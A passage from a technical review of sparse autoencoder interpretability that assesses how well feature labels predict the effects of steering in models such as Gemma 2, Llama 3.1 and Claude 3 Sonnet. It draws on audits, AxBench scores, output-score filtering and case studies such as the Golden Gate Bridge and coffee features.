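Omitting features that fire occasionally is more serious. Paulo and colleagues excluded features that fired on fewer than 200 of the ten million tokens, and on average about 30% of the features in a layer of these SAEs fire that rarely. The excluded features may matter for causal effects. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared how often each feature fired with whether it counted as causal, across 20 SAEs of four types. In three types, rarely firing features were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.10 and −0.70. In the fourth, TopK, they were less likely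 to be causal (+0.74), which the study attributes to the way TopK ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires. The Gemma SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used have yet another design, so the finding applies to them only by analogy.

### An audit of fifty labels

The most direct count comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, participants in the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR. They examined labels for the first 50 of about 16,000 features in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels from passages that activated each feature, using EleutherAI's delphi library. They compared each label with one written by a person and checked it against five criteria, one of which was that a label should mention any clear effect the feature has on the model's output.

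Nineteen labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The remaining seven described input patterns for features that seemed easier to explain by the tokens they promote. These last seven make up 14% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 26%.

This audit selected features by their position in the SAE, without first requiring their labels to pass a test, so it is more representative of its layer than the comparison of 100 pairs. But it covers only one late layer. Paulo and colleagues found that effects on the output are easier to describe in later layers, so the share of features with effects their labels miss may be lower in earlier layers. On the other hand, the audit put each failed label in only one category, so a label that was too narrow and also omitted an effect might not be among the seven. The researchers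 made the judgements themselves, and they say only that the seven features appear to belong to this group.

Feature 11, one of the seven, shows why ordinary scores don't expose the problem. A human expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. That description scored 55% on detection, while delphi's label, which described input patterns, scored 85.5%. Someone choosing between them by detection score would keep the label that omits the effect.

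Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an AI agent that could test its own hypotheses, look up promoted tokens and steer the model. On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 80.9% on detection, compared with 85.1% for delphi's labels and 58.0% for labels by human experts who had also used steering. The agent rarely steered the model, because what it learned from steering did not raise its detection or fuzzing scores. Giving a labeller evidence about effects may therefore change its labels little if its only goal is to predict activations.

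The experts' labels scored low for other reasons too. For a feature that fires on "so far", the experts' label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%, while delphi's label named only "so far" and scored 97.5%. The researchers suspect that scoring models have trouble applying descriptions with many qualifications. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate how much mentioning effects lowers a label's score.

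### Effects that promoted tokens don't show

All these counts treat promoted tokens as the main evidence of a feature's effect, so they can miss features that act in other ways. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted the features that promote a coherent group of tokens. They required a feature's top ten tokens to be similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and its influence to be concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to more than half in the last.

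These percentages depend on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each of the three at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer necessarily passed each condition. Stricter or looser cut-offs would change the totals, although the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they tried other values. The spelling condition also favours lists such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust" over lists such as "week", "month" and "year", which may have an equally clear theme.

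Features that passed the conditions had the effects their tokens suggested. When Liu and Deng ablated one of these features, the logit of its top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparable features that had failed, the typical change was 0.02 to 0.13.

Some of the features that failed still affect the computation through attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on at each position. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to identify features that should strongly affect either which tokens a position in the next layer attends to or how much attention that position receives from later ones. Ablating features of the first kind typically changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating matched features. For the second kind, the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large. In both Gemma models, features without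 a coherent token list tended to be more involved in attention than features with one.

A feature that redirects attention may have a precise role without promoting any recognisable set of words. An activation-based label and a description written from promoted tokens would probably both omit that role, so comparing them might not reveal the omission. Counts of features whose labels miss effects may therefore be too low when they are based on token lists. Liu and Deng did not check any activation-based labels, so their results don't show by how much.

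Hoang and colleagues found that few features change the logits in the same way across contexts, so even a correct list of tokens may apply only to some prompts.

### How far to trust each figure

The audit's 14% is the closest estimate of the share of labels that miss a describable effect, but it is based on seven features in one layer. The other figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged or read as a range of estimates.

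| Figure | What it counts | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Slight negative correlation (Paulo and colleagues) | Whether features with worse labels have more describable effects, at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B | Leaves out rarely active features; nearly absent at other depths |
| 59 of 100 (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Features whose label and promoted tokens differ in some way | Too low because of the selection by test results; too high if read as misleading labels |
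| 13 of 100 (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Features whose label and promoted tokens seem unrelated | Probably too low for the same reason, though some output descriptions may be wrong |
| Up to 29% (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Features in some Gemma 2 SAEs that have no activating passages | Too high for features that can never fire, and an upper extreme across SAEs |
| 576 of 1,850 (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Apparently dead features that fired on prompts built from output evidence | Too low for features that could fire; no control for the value of the descriptions |
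| 7 of 50 (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | Labels that describe inputs where the output seems the better guide | Late layer may raise it; one category per failure may lower it |
| 24 to 26% (Liu and Deng) | Gemma 2 features that promote a coherent group of tokens | Depends on the cut-offs; omits effects on attention |

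## Choosing features to steer by their labels

If labels predict effects, steering with a feature whose label names a concept should be a good way to make a model write about that concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other steering methods and found that it did poorly. Later studies dispute the result and disagree on whether the problem is the labels, the rule for choosing features or the features themselves.

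### A benchmark built from labels

AxBench takes its concepts from existing labels. Its main set covers 500 SAE features in each of two layers of Gemma 2 9B, and each concept is the Neuronpedia label of one feature. To test SAE steering, the researchers turn up that feature while the model answers ordinary instructions. A judge model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it is fluent ($f$) and whether it responds to the instruction ($i$). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the ratings,

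$$H=\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1f+\frac1i},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero.

Two answers from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which later used the same ratings, show how the scoring works. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned against drinking too much. The answer was rated 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, so it scored 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This answer was rated 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0, even though the label had predicted the effect exactly. A low score on AxBench can therefore mean that the label was wrong or that the steering was too disruptive.

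| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen by activation | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting tells the model to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples of it. ReFT-r1 and difference in means each produce a single direction to add to the activations. ReFT-r1 learns this direction through training, while difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAE features did worse than all of these methods. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, a mean of 0.191 would mean about one success in five.

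Difference in means finds its direction without using feature labels, yet in layer 31 it scored only 0.158, barely more than the SAE features. Much of the difficulty in that layer may therefore come from steering with one direction, however it is found. But ReFT-r1 also uses one direction and scored 0.401, so better directions exist.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the quality of the labels. The last row of the table tests that explanation. For each concept, they searched for the SAE feature whose highest activation best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. They scored features by the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over the benchmark's models and layers, the new features scored 0.917, compared with 0.695 for the features that had supplied the labels. The original labels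 were thus mediocre descriptions of their features' inputs, but steering with the better-fitting features was no more effective, with an average steering score of 0.157 compared with 0.165 for the original features.

### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench tested the wrong features. They distinguish features that mainly detect what is in the text from features that mainly influence what the model writes next, and propose a score for each role. Both scores start from $\ell$, the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens.

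For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each on which it fires most strongly. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share that also appear in the logit-lens list:

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they run the model once on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature turned up by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that text. They find the token in $\ell$ that is now most likely, $\ell^*$, with probability $p(\ell^*)$ and rank $r(\ell^*)$ among the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. They compute

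$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*),\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}}.$$

In practice, the rank has little effect on the output score. At most 100 tokens can each have a probability of 1% or more, so a token that reaches 1% ranks in the top 100 of roughly 256,000, and the bracket is then at least 0.9996. On a neutral opening, the output score is therefore close to the steered model's probability for the most likely listed token.

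One feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary" at the top of its list and fires most strongly on the same word. Its input score is therefore high, at 0.822, but its output score is only 0.000005. When the feature was steered at medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with text about a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son. At high strength, it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to represent the word the model has just read, which later layers use to predict what usually follows.

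A feature in layer 22 has variants of "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model continued the same opening with a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At too high a strength, it only repeated "hair".

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most features scored high on at most one, partly because high input scores are concentrated in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Even features that scored high on both often had unexpected effects. Steering a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses", and steering one for "missions" produced "statement". Across the sample, features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly accompany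 their top token.

Neither score uses a label, so the finding does not show that features with good labels steer badly. The input score measures whether a feature fires on the same tokens it promotes, and a feature can have a clear activation pattern without doing so. For example, a feature that fired on "my dog" and promoted "barked" would have an input score of zero, though the label "dogs" would describe both its activations and its effect fairly well. High values of both scores may also be rare because text seldom repeats a word immediately, so a feature that detects a word and promotes the same word next would rarely help a model predict the next word.

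A low output score is also ambiguous, because the feature may have little effect or may have a clear effect on tokens outside its logit-lens list. The "primary" feature may be the second case, since its steered texts drifted towards schools, though Arad and colleagues classify the medium-strength text as showing no steering effect.

### How much filtering helps

Arad and colleagues select features for steering by discarding those with an output score below a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 removes about 60% of features. This threshold is low, since a feature passes if strong steering gives just one of its 20 listed tokens a probability of about 1%.

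In their main test, the model continued 50 neutral openings with up to 20 tokens each, and the researchers counted the generated tokens that were in the feature's logit-lens list. Without filtering, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text. The 0.01 threshold raised it by about 0.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. A threshold of 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. But the output score is based on the probability of these same tokens, so the improvement mostly shows that a feature that promotes its listed tokens after one opening also does so after others.

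AxBench is a more independent test because its judge reads the label. It is the source of the paper's headline claim, that filtering improves SAE steering two to three times. The claim compares the filtered scores, 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues published, which gives ratios of 2.9 and 3.4. Arad and colleagues also ran the benchmark without a filter, and those results are a better baseline:

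| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The best filter improved the score over this baseline by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. With the 0.01 threshold, the gain was only 15 to 17%. Most of the headline improvement in layer 31 was present before any filtering.

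The unfiltered scores are higher than the published ones because the two teams ran the benchmark differently. Arad and colleagues used different instructions, a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a different order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and can give a much higher one. For example, if one answer is rated 2, 2 and 0 for concept, fluency and instruction, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 under AxBench's method, so their average is 0. Under the other method, the average ratings are 1, 2 and 1, and the score is 1.2.

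The same differences affect the comparison with other steering methods. Arad and colleagues conclude that filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 in layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401, but the ReFT-r1 score comes from AxBench's original judge and averaging. They also report that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's score in layer 20. That percentage matches dividing by LoRA's score of 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, which would lower the percentage to 87%.

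Filtering also changes which concepts the average covers. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the average rather than replacing the feature with a better one. The other methods were tested on every concept, including those the filter removed. The paper doesn't give the number of concepts left at each threshold, so the loss of coverage is unknown.

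The filter is still useful for choosing which features to steer from a labelled list. It takes about six seconds per feature, and the scores in layer 31 rose each time the filter was made stricter. Arad and colleagues blame poor steering on the rule for choosing features, and their baseline supports a modest version of that claim. Even with the strictest filter, the features averaged about half the score of prompting.

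### Features matched to human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen reached a different conclusion with a method that chooses features mainly by their activations. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They then looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B that fire often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others.

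A feature "predicts" a tag for a post if it fires on more than a fraction $\tau$ of the post's tokens. Let $TP$ be the number of correct predictions, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of tagged posts that the feature misses. The match between feature and tag is

$$F=\max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts that have the tag and $\pi_0$ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so one false alarm costs as much as ten misses. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum.

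On several forums, these features scored about as well as AxBench's published LoRA result, but below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, the results fell only modestly. They call this surprising, because it means that features chosen by activations alone had effects that matched their tags. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that a description of a feature's inputs can predict its effects.

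The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA's published score is for Neuronpedia labels, and short tags are probably easier to work into a text. Prompting also did better with the tags than with Neuronpedia labels. The ratings for the concept alone allow a fairer comparison, since features and prompts had the same tags. On those ratings, the features scored close to prompting, while random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored much lower.

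The method also keeps only the best matches and ignores tags that no feature fits, so a person who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find it missing. The researchers adjusted some settings to improve the concept ratings in layer 32, so steering results did influence the method there. They kept layer 17 and four forums out of this tuning and mostly saw similar results. They did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

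Jørgensen and Hansen blame the way Neuronpedia's labels were written and conclude that the features themselves are better than AxBench suggested. But part of the improvement they found must come from which features they chose, not from better wording. When they restored the Neuronpedia labels to the features their method had selected and steered again, these features did better than random features with Neuronpedia labels, even without the output score.

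Choosing by activation may have worked here but not in AxBench because the two methods select features with different activation patterns. Wu and colleagues used a feature's highest activation in a text, so a feature that fires on a single telling word can be chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen required a feature to fire on at least 5% of a post's tokens, which favours features that follow the topic of a whole passage. Turning up such a feature may be more likely to change the topic than turning up one like "primary", which marks a word. Neither study tests this explanation, and the studies also differ in their concepts and in how they set the steering strength.

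The judge's mistakes add some uncertainty. In one answer, a feature matched to "ornithology" made the model describe Walt Disney as a bird that grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge scored the concept 0. In another, a feature matched to "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge again gave a 0. Jørgensen and Hansen found several such cases but did not estimate how common they are.

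### Ranking features by their statistics

Some researchers skip labels and choose features by comparing activations on two sets of texts, for example toxic and polite ones. They rank features by the difference and steer with the top $k$ together. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such rankings on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Adding more features helped at first, but performance then levelled off or fell.

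They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random draw from ranks 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100, so the ranking isn't optimal. This is a weak result, though, because some of the 32 sets would probably beat the original by chance if features in that range were about equally useful.

Liu, Wang and Zou blame the selection rule and the way an SAE can split one concept over several features, some of which rank low. To fix this, they add features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, ranking and task in the main experiment, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. Either the low-ranked features matter less than Liu, Wang and Zou suggest, or looking for similar directions is a poor way to find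 them.

In their results for making Gemma less toxic, the five top-ranked features under one method had Neuronpedia labels about creativity in the arts, differing values in relationships, medical test results, strong anger and vulgar sexual language. Someone choosing by label might have picked only the last two. They didn't steer the five separately, so the other three may have misleading labels or may be poor choices. Rankings by activation can be wrong about individual features. When Guo and colleagues picked the features with the steepest relation between activation and output, steering had the opposite of the predicted effect in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

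*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) looks for the cause in the features themselves. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two properties. Stability is how consistently steering a feature changes the logits in the same direction across contexts. Collateral spread is how many features in a later layer also change, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. Duan then tried to predict both from statistics available before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, which features fire with it, and how strongly it affects the logits directly.

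When opposite effects were counted as inconsistent, predicted stability had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with measured stability. Duan also compared new features predicted to behave well with new features predicted to behave badly. In GPT-2 small, the first group was more stable (0.61 against 0.54, where 1 is perfect consistency along one line) and had less collateral spread. In Llama 3.1 8B, the groups differed only in collateral spread, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit was small. Even the features predicted to behave well had a stability of about 0.2 in Llama and Gemma, which fits Hoang and colleagues' finding that few features have one consistent effect. The most useful statistic differed between models. Duan used no text labels, so the problem found in this study lies in the feature and its SAE.

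In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They first selected features more active on unsafe requests than on neutral text, then discarded those with little effect on the output, much as Arad and colleagues had done. Of the 100 features that remained in layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 still did not reach the target at any strength tested, while all 300 in Llama 3.1 8B did. The researchers did not compare these features with random ones, so some of the successes may be a general reaction to strong steering.

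Features with more similar neighbours tended to need less steering, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along such a feature's direction also pushes along its neighbours' directions. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that features in crowded regions also had more collateral spread. Together, these results suggest that some features are easy to steer because steering them activates a whole group of features. If so, one feature's label would describe only part of the effect. However, the results come from different models, and neither study compares the effect with the labels.

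### Labels that hold at only one strength

Whether a label appears correct can also depend on steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examined a feature in Qwen3 1.7B whose top-activating examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement by the model that it is an AI. Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At the highest strength tested, they disappeared, although the label would lead one to expect more of them. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of the answers were fully coherent.

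The researchers found a cleaner switch in Gemma 2 2B, where steering a similar feature in the negative direction replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we". They think the label failed to predict this because it describes the text around the feature's normal activation, not the effect of steering. It is unclear how often such switches occur. A planned search through 50 highly ranked features found no more coherent ones. The researchers attribute this to the text breaking down at the steering strengths where a switch might appear.

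Researchers can easily miss such changes if they test a label at a single strength, or if they try many strengths and report results at the best one for each feature, as Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen did. In the second case, a good score means that the label fits the effect at some strength, but a person steering the feature still has to find out which one.

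## Case studies of steering named features

Benchmark scores average over many features, so they show little about the effect of amplifying a particular one. Researchers have described individual examples in detail since 2024. The best known is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose effect closely matched its label.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. One of them fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and more weakly on similar bridges and other landmarks. Clamping it to ten times its highest observed activation made the model describe itself as the bridge.

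Anthropic then let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* says that the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that when one user asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The researchers had interpreted the feature only from contexts that activate it and then steered it where it was inactive, so the match between label and effect was real evidence for the label. Labels for other features also predicted the effects of steering. Turning up a feature for code errors made the model report an error in a correct program. When the researchers turned the same feature far down and gave the model a program with a bug, it produced the output that the program would have given without the bug.

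These case studies don't give a success rate. Templeton and colleagues chose the features because their interpretations were straightforward, and they warn that the examples aren't representative. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. If only one in a thousand of those steered as labelled, there would still be about 12,000 successes to choose from. Even if 29 randomly chosen features all steered as labelled, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence.

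In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to repeat the demonstration by making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refer to the Eiffel Tower just as persistently, and found it "not as easy as one might think".

Templeton and colleagues also found, on two prompts, that how strongly a feature fired had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of ablating it, compared with 0.81 for a gradient-based estimate. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. But the five with the largest effects had labels that fitted the roles they seemed to play: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

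### Twenty-nine features linked to social bias

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen a feature's effects diverge from what its activations would suggest. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported some evidence of such a divergence. The study used Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now long out of date, but it measured the effects of named features quantitatively instead of relying on single conversations.

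The researchers steered 29 features with labels about subjects such as ageism, gender stereotypes and political neutrality, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They first measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy fell little at strengths between roughly −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range. However, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a feature with no effect would also leave accuracy intact.

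Within the safe range, the researchers measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, and recorded how often the model chose anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers to multiple-choice questions. The table gives some of the reported changes between steering strengths of −5 and 5. It isn't always clear from the post whether they are percentages or percentage points.

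| Feature | Effect close to the label | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias up 10% | Age bias up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% | Not reported |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers down 47% | Not applicable |

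Some features were useful for their labelled purpose. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives and balance from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

The gender feature is harder to judge. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) prints the model's completions of a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model gave versions with both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of addressing the sentence. The label correctly predicted the subject of the text at 5, but someone who took "awareness" to mean less bias would have been wrong. The activating passages that Templeton and colleagues print are a better guide, because several of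 them state which jobs women mostly do, as the steered model did.

The rise in age bias is more clearly surprising, since neither the label nor those passages mention age. It could still be partly noise, because there were 261 changes to look through (29 features times nine kinds of bias) and the researchers estimated each answer rate from only ten samples per question.

The pro-life feature changed the immigration answers more than the immigration feature did, although it doesn't appear to activate on text about immigration. When Durmus and colleagues used an ordinary prompt to tell the model to generally oppose abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it to generally support abortion rights. The model evidently associates opposition to abortion with opposition to immigration, so the feature may represent opposition to abortion, as labelled,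 and still affect answers about immigration. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for the context in which a feature activates to match its effect on the output.

### Coffee features in Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues repeated the main demonstrations with Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of 32 SAEs, one per layer, each with about 32,800 features. Their main example was a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on English words such as "coffee" and "espresso" and on their German and Japanese equivalents, and its activation rose as test sentences became more closely related to coffee.

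Steering also had the effects that the labels predicted. Turning the feature up changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Another prompt asked about a part of a Swedish breakfast grown mainly in Brazil, and turning the feature down changed the answer from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". More abstract labels also predicted the effects of steering. A feature for regret and sadness made the model complete "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with the day its narrator went blind.

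The steering strength needed for this varied widely. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee". The table compares them with the main example on the favourite-drink prompt at strengths of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50.

| Feature | Readable text that mentions coffee | Text breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, "references to coffee" | At 2, in passing | From 5 |
| Layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms" | From 2 to 10 | From 20 |
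| Layer 19, "references to coffee" | From 5 to 20 | From 30 |
| Layer 29, "references to coffee" | From 10 to 30 | At 50 |

Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering works best in the middle layers, is chaotic in early ones and has little influence in late ones. The layer 29 feature only partly fits this pattern, because steering with it worked well at a high enough strength. The paper lists strength as a number that multiplies the feature's direction. The coffee features in deeper layers had higher activations, so the same multiplier changed them less relative to their usual range. This may explain some of the difference between layers.

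Features also depended on context in ways their labels didn't describe. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone, but did fire after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Turning it up produced mentions of cold water at a strength of 5 and wine at 10, but not coffee. Another feature, labelled with the origins and effects of coffee, fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which is consistent with its label.

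These examples are hand-picked, like Anthropic's demonstrations. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on steering for safety. That is a fair argument against trusting labels unchecked, because one counterexample refutes the claim that they always work. But hand-picked examples don't show how often labels fail. Measuring that requires large-sample output tests like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Individual cases can reveal the cause of a failure, and the failures here have at least three different causes.

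### Three causes of failure

Some labels are wrong about which inputs activate the feature. The "references to coffee" feature in layer 29 fires on the letters "coff" in "coffeeshop" and "coffin", but not on the word "coffee", which has its own token. When Ronge and colleagues turned it down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "Morocco" also fires on words such as "morsel". Turning it up changed the answer to a question about a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, as the label would predict, but in a text about someone's day it produced repeated mentions of "morning". A third feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fires on photographic exposure, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras.

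In all three cases, the effect followed the feature's actual activation pattern. A more careful description of the inputs would have predicted it, so these failures don't show that activations are uninformative about effects. However, turning up the coffin feature did make the model write about coffee, so its label would have passed a test that only turned features up.

A label can also correctly describe the inputs that activate a feature without predicting how steering the feature changes the model's output. This failure would show a general limit of activation-based labels, but the case studies contain few clear examples. The pro-life feature is probably the best, although Anthropic warns that its labels may not be entirely accurate. Two cases from Ronge and colleagues are less clear. In one, a small increase in a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer,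 and only a larger increase produced tennis. But the paper shows just one continuation per setting, and it prints two different unsteered continuations of the favourite-drink prompt, so the switch to soccer could be ordinary variation.

The other case is a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics". When asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at three different strengths, so chance is a less likely explanation for the absence of pigeons. Ronge and colleagues describe the accompanying facts as correct, but at the highest strength the model gave the robin's weight as 465 grams, about six times the real figure. At a lower strength, it said the robin was known for flying long distances. Both details fit a racing pigeon better, so the feature may have had roughly the labelled effect without making the model write "pigeon".

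Finally, steering can make the text incoherent. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their observed range to get interesting results, but extreme values made the model repeat one token indefinitely. In Llama, a feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at a strength of 5, hot tea followed by coffee at 6, and a jumble of words about tea and grinding at 8. Incoherent output is poor evidence for or against a label. At a strength of 5, the layer 6 feature made the model write little except "coffee", which a judge looking for keywords would count as a success but which would score zero for fluency on AxBench.

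Trying several steering strengths can help distinguish an effect that the label omits from a breakdown of the model, but not always. When Ronge and colleagues set the wine and coffee feature to −20, the model continued a sentence about an ideal breakfast with fairly fluent text about bags for books and clothes. At −30, it produced strings of numbers and fragments of words. The text about bags could be an effect that the feature's label omits, or the first sign that the model was breaking down.

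## Combining activation-based and output-based descriptions

The passages that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes each give only part of the evidence about it, so a description based on both should predict more than one based on either alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that combined descriptions did best on their input and output tests. The scores support this well for Gemma 2, but less well for the other models.

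The researchers estimate that collecting both kinds of output evidence for every MLP feature in Gemma 2 2B takes about 1% as much computation as finding the activating passages.

### Raw evidence or finished descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried three ways of combining the evidence. In a raw combination, the explainer model receives a feature's five top-activating passages together with the token lists from VocabProj (the logit lens), TokenChange (measured changes under clamping) or both. It then writes one or two sentences on what triggers the feature and what the feature does once triggered. In a joined description, the researchers place the finished descriptions one after another. They also had a language model summarise the finished descriptions, but the summaries consistently did worse.

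The table gives the percentage that passed each test, with the input score first. Guessing would score 33% on the output test.

| Description | Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based label | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Passages + VocabProj, raw | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
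| Passages + TokenChange, raw | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
| VocabProj + TokenChange, raw | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
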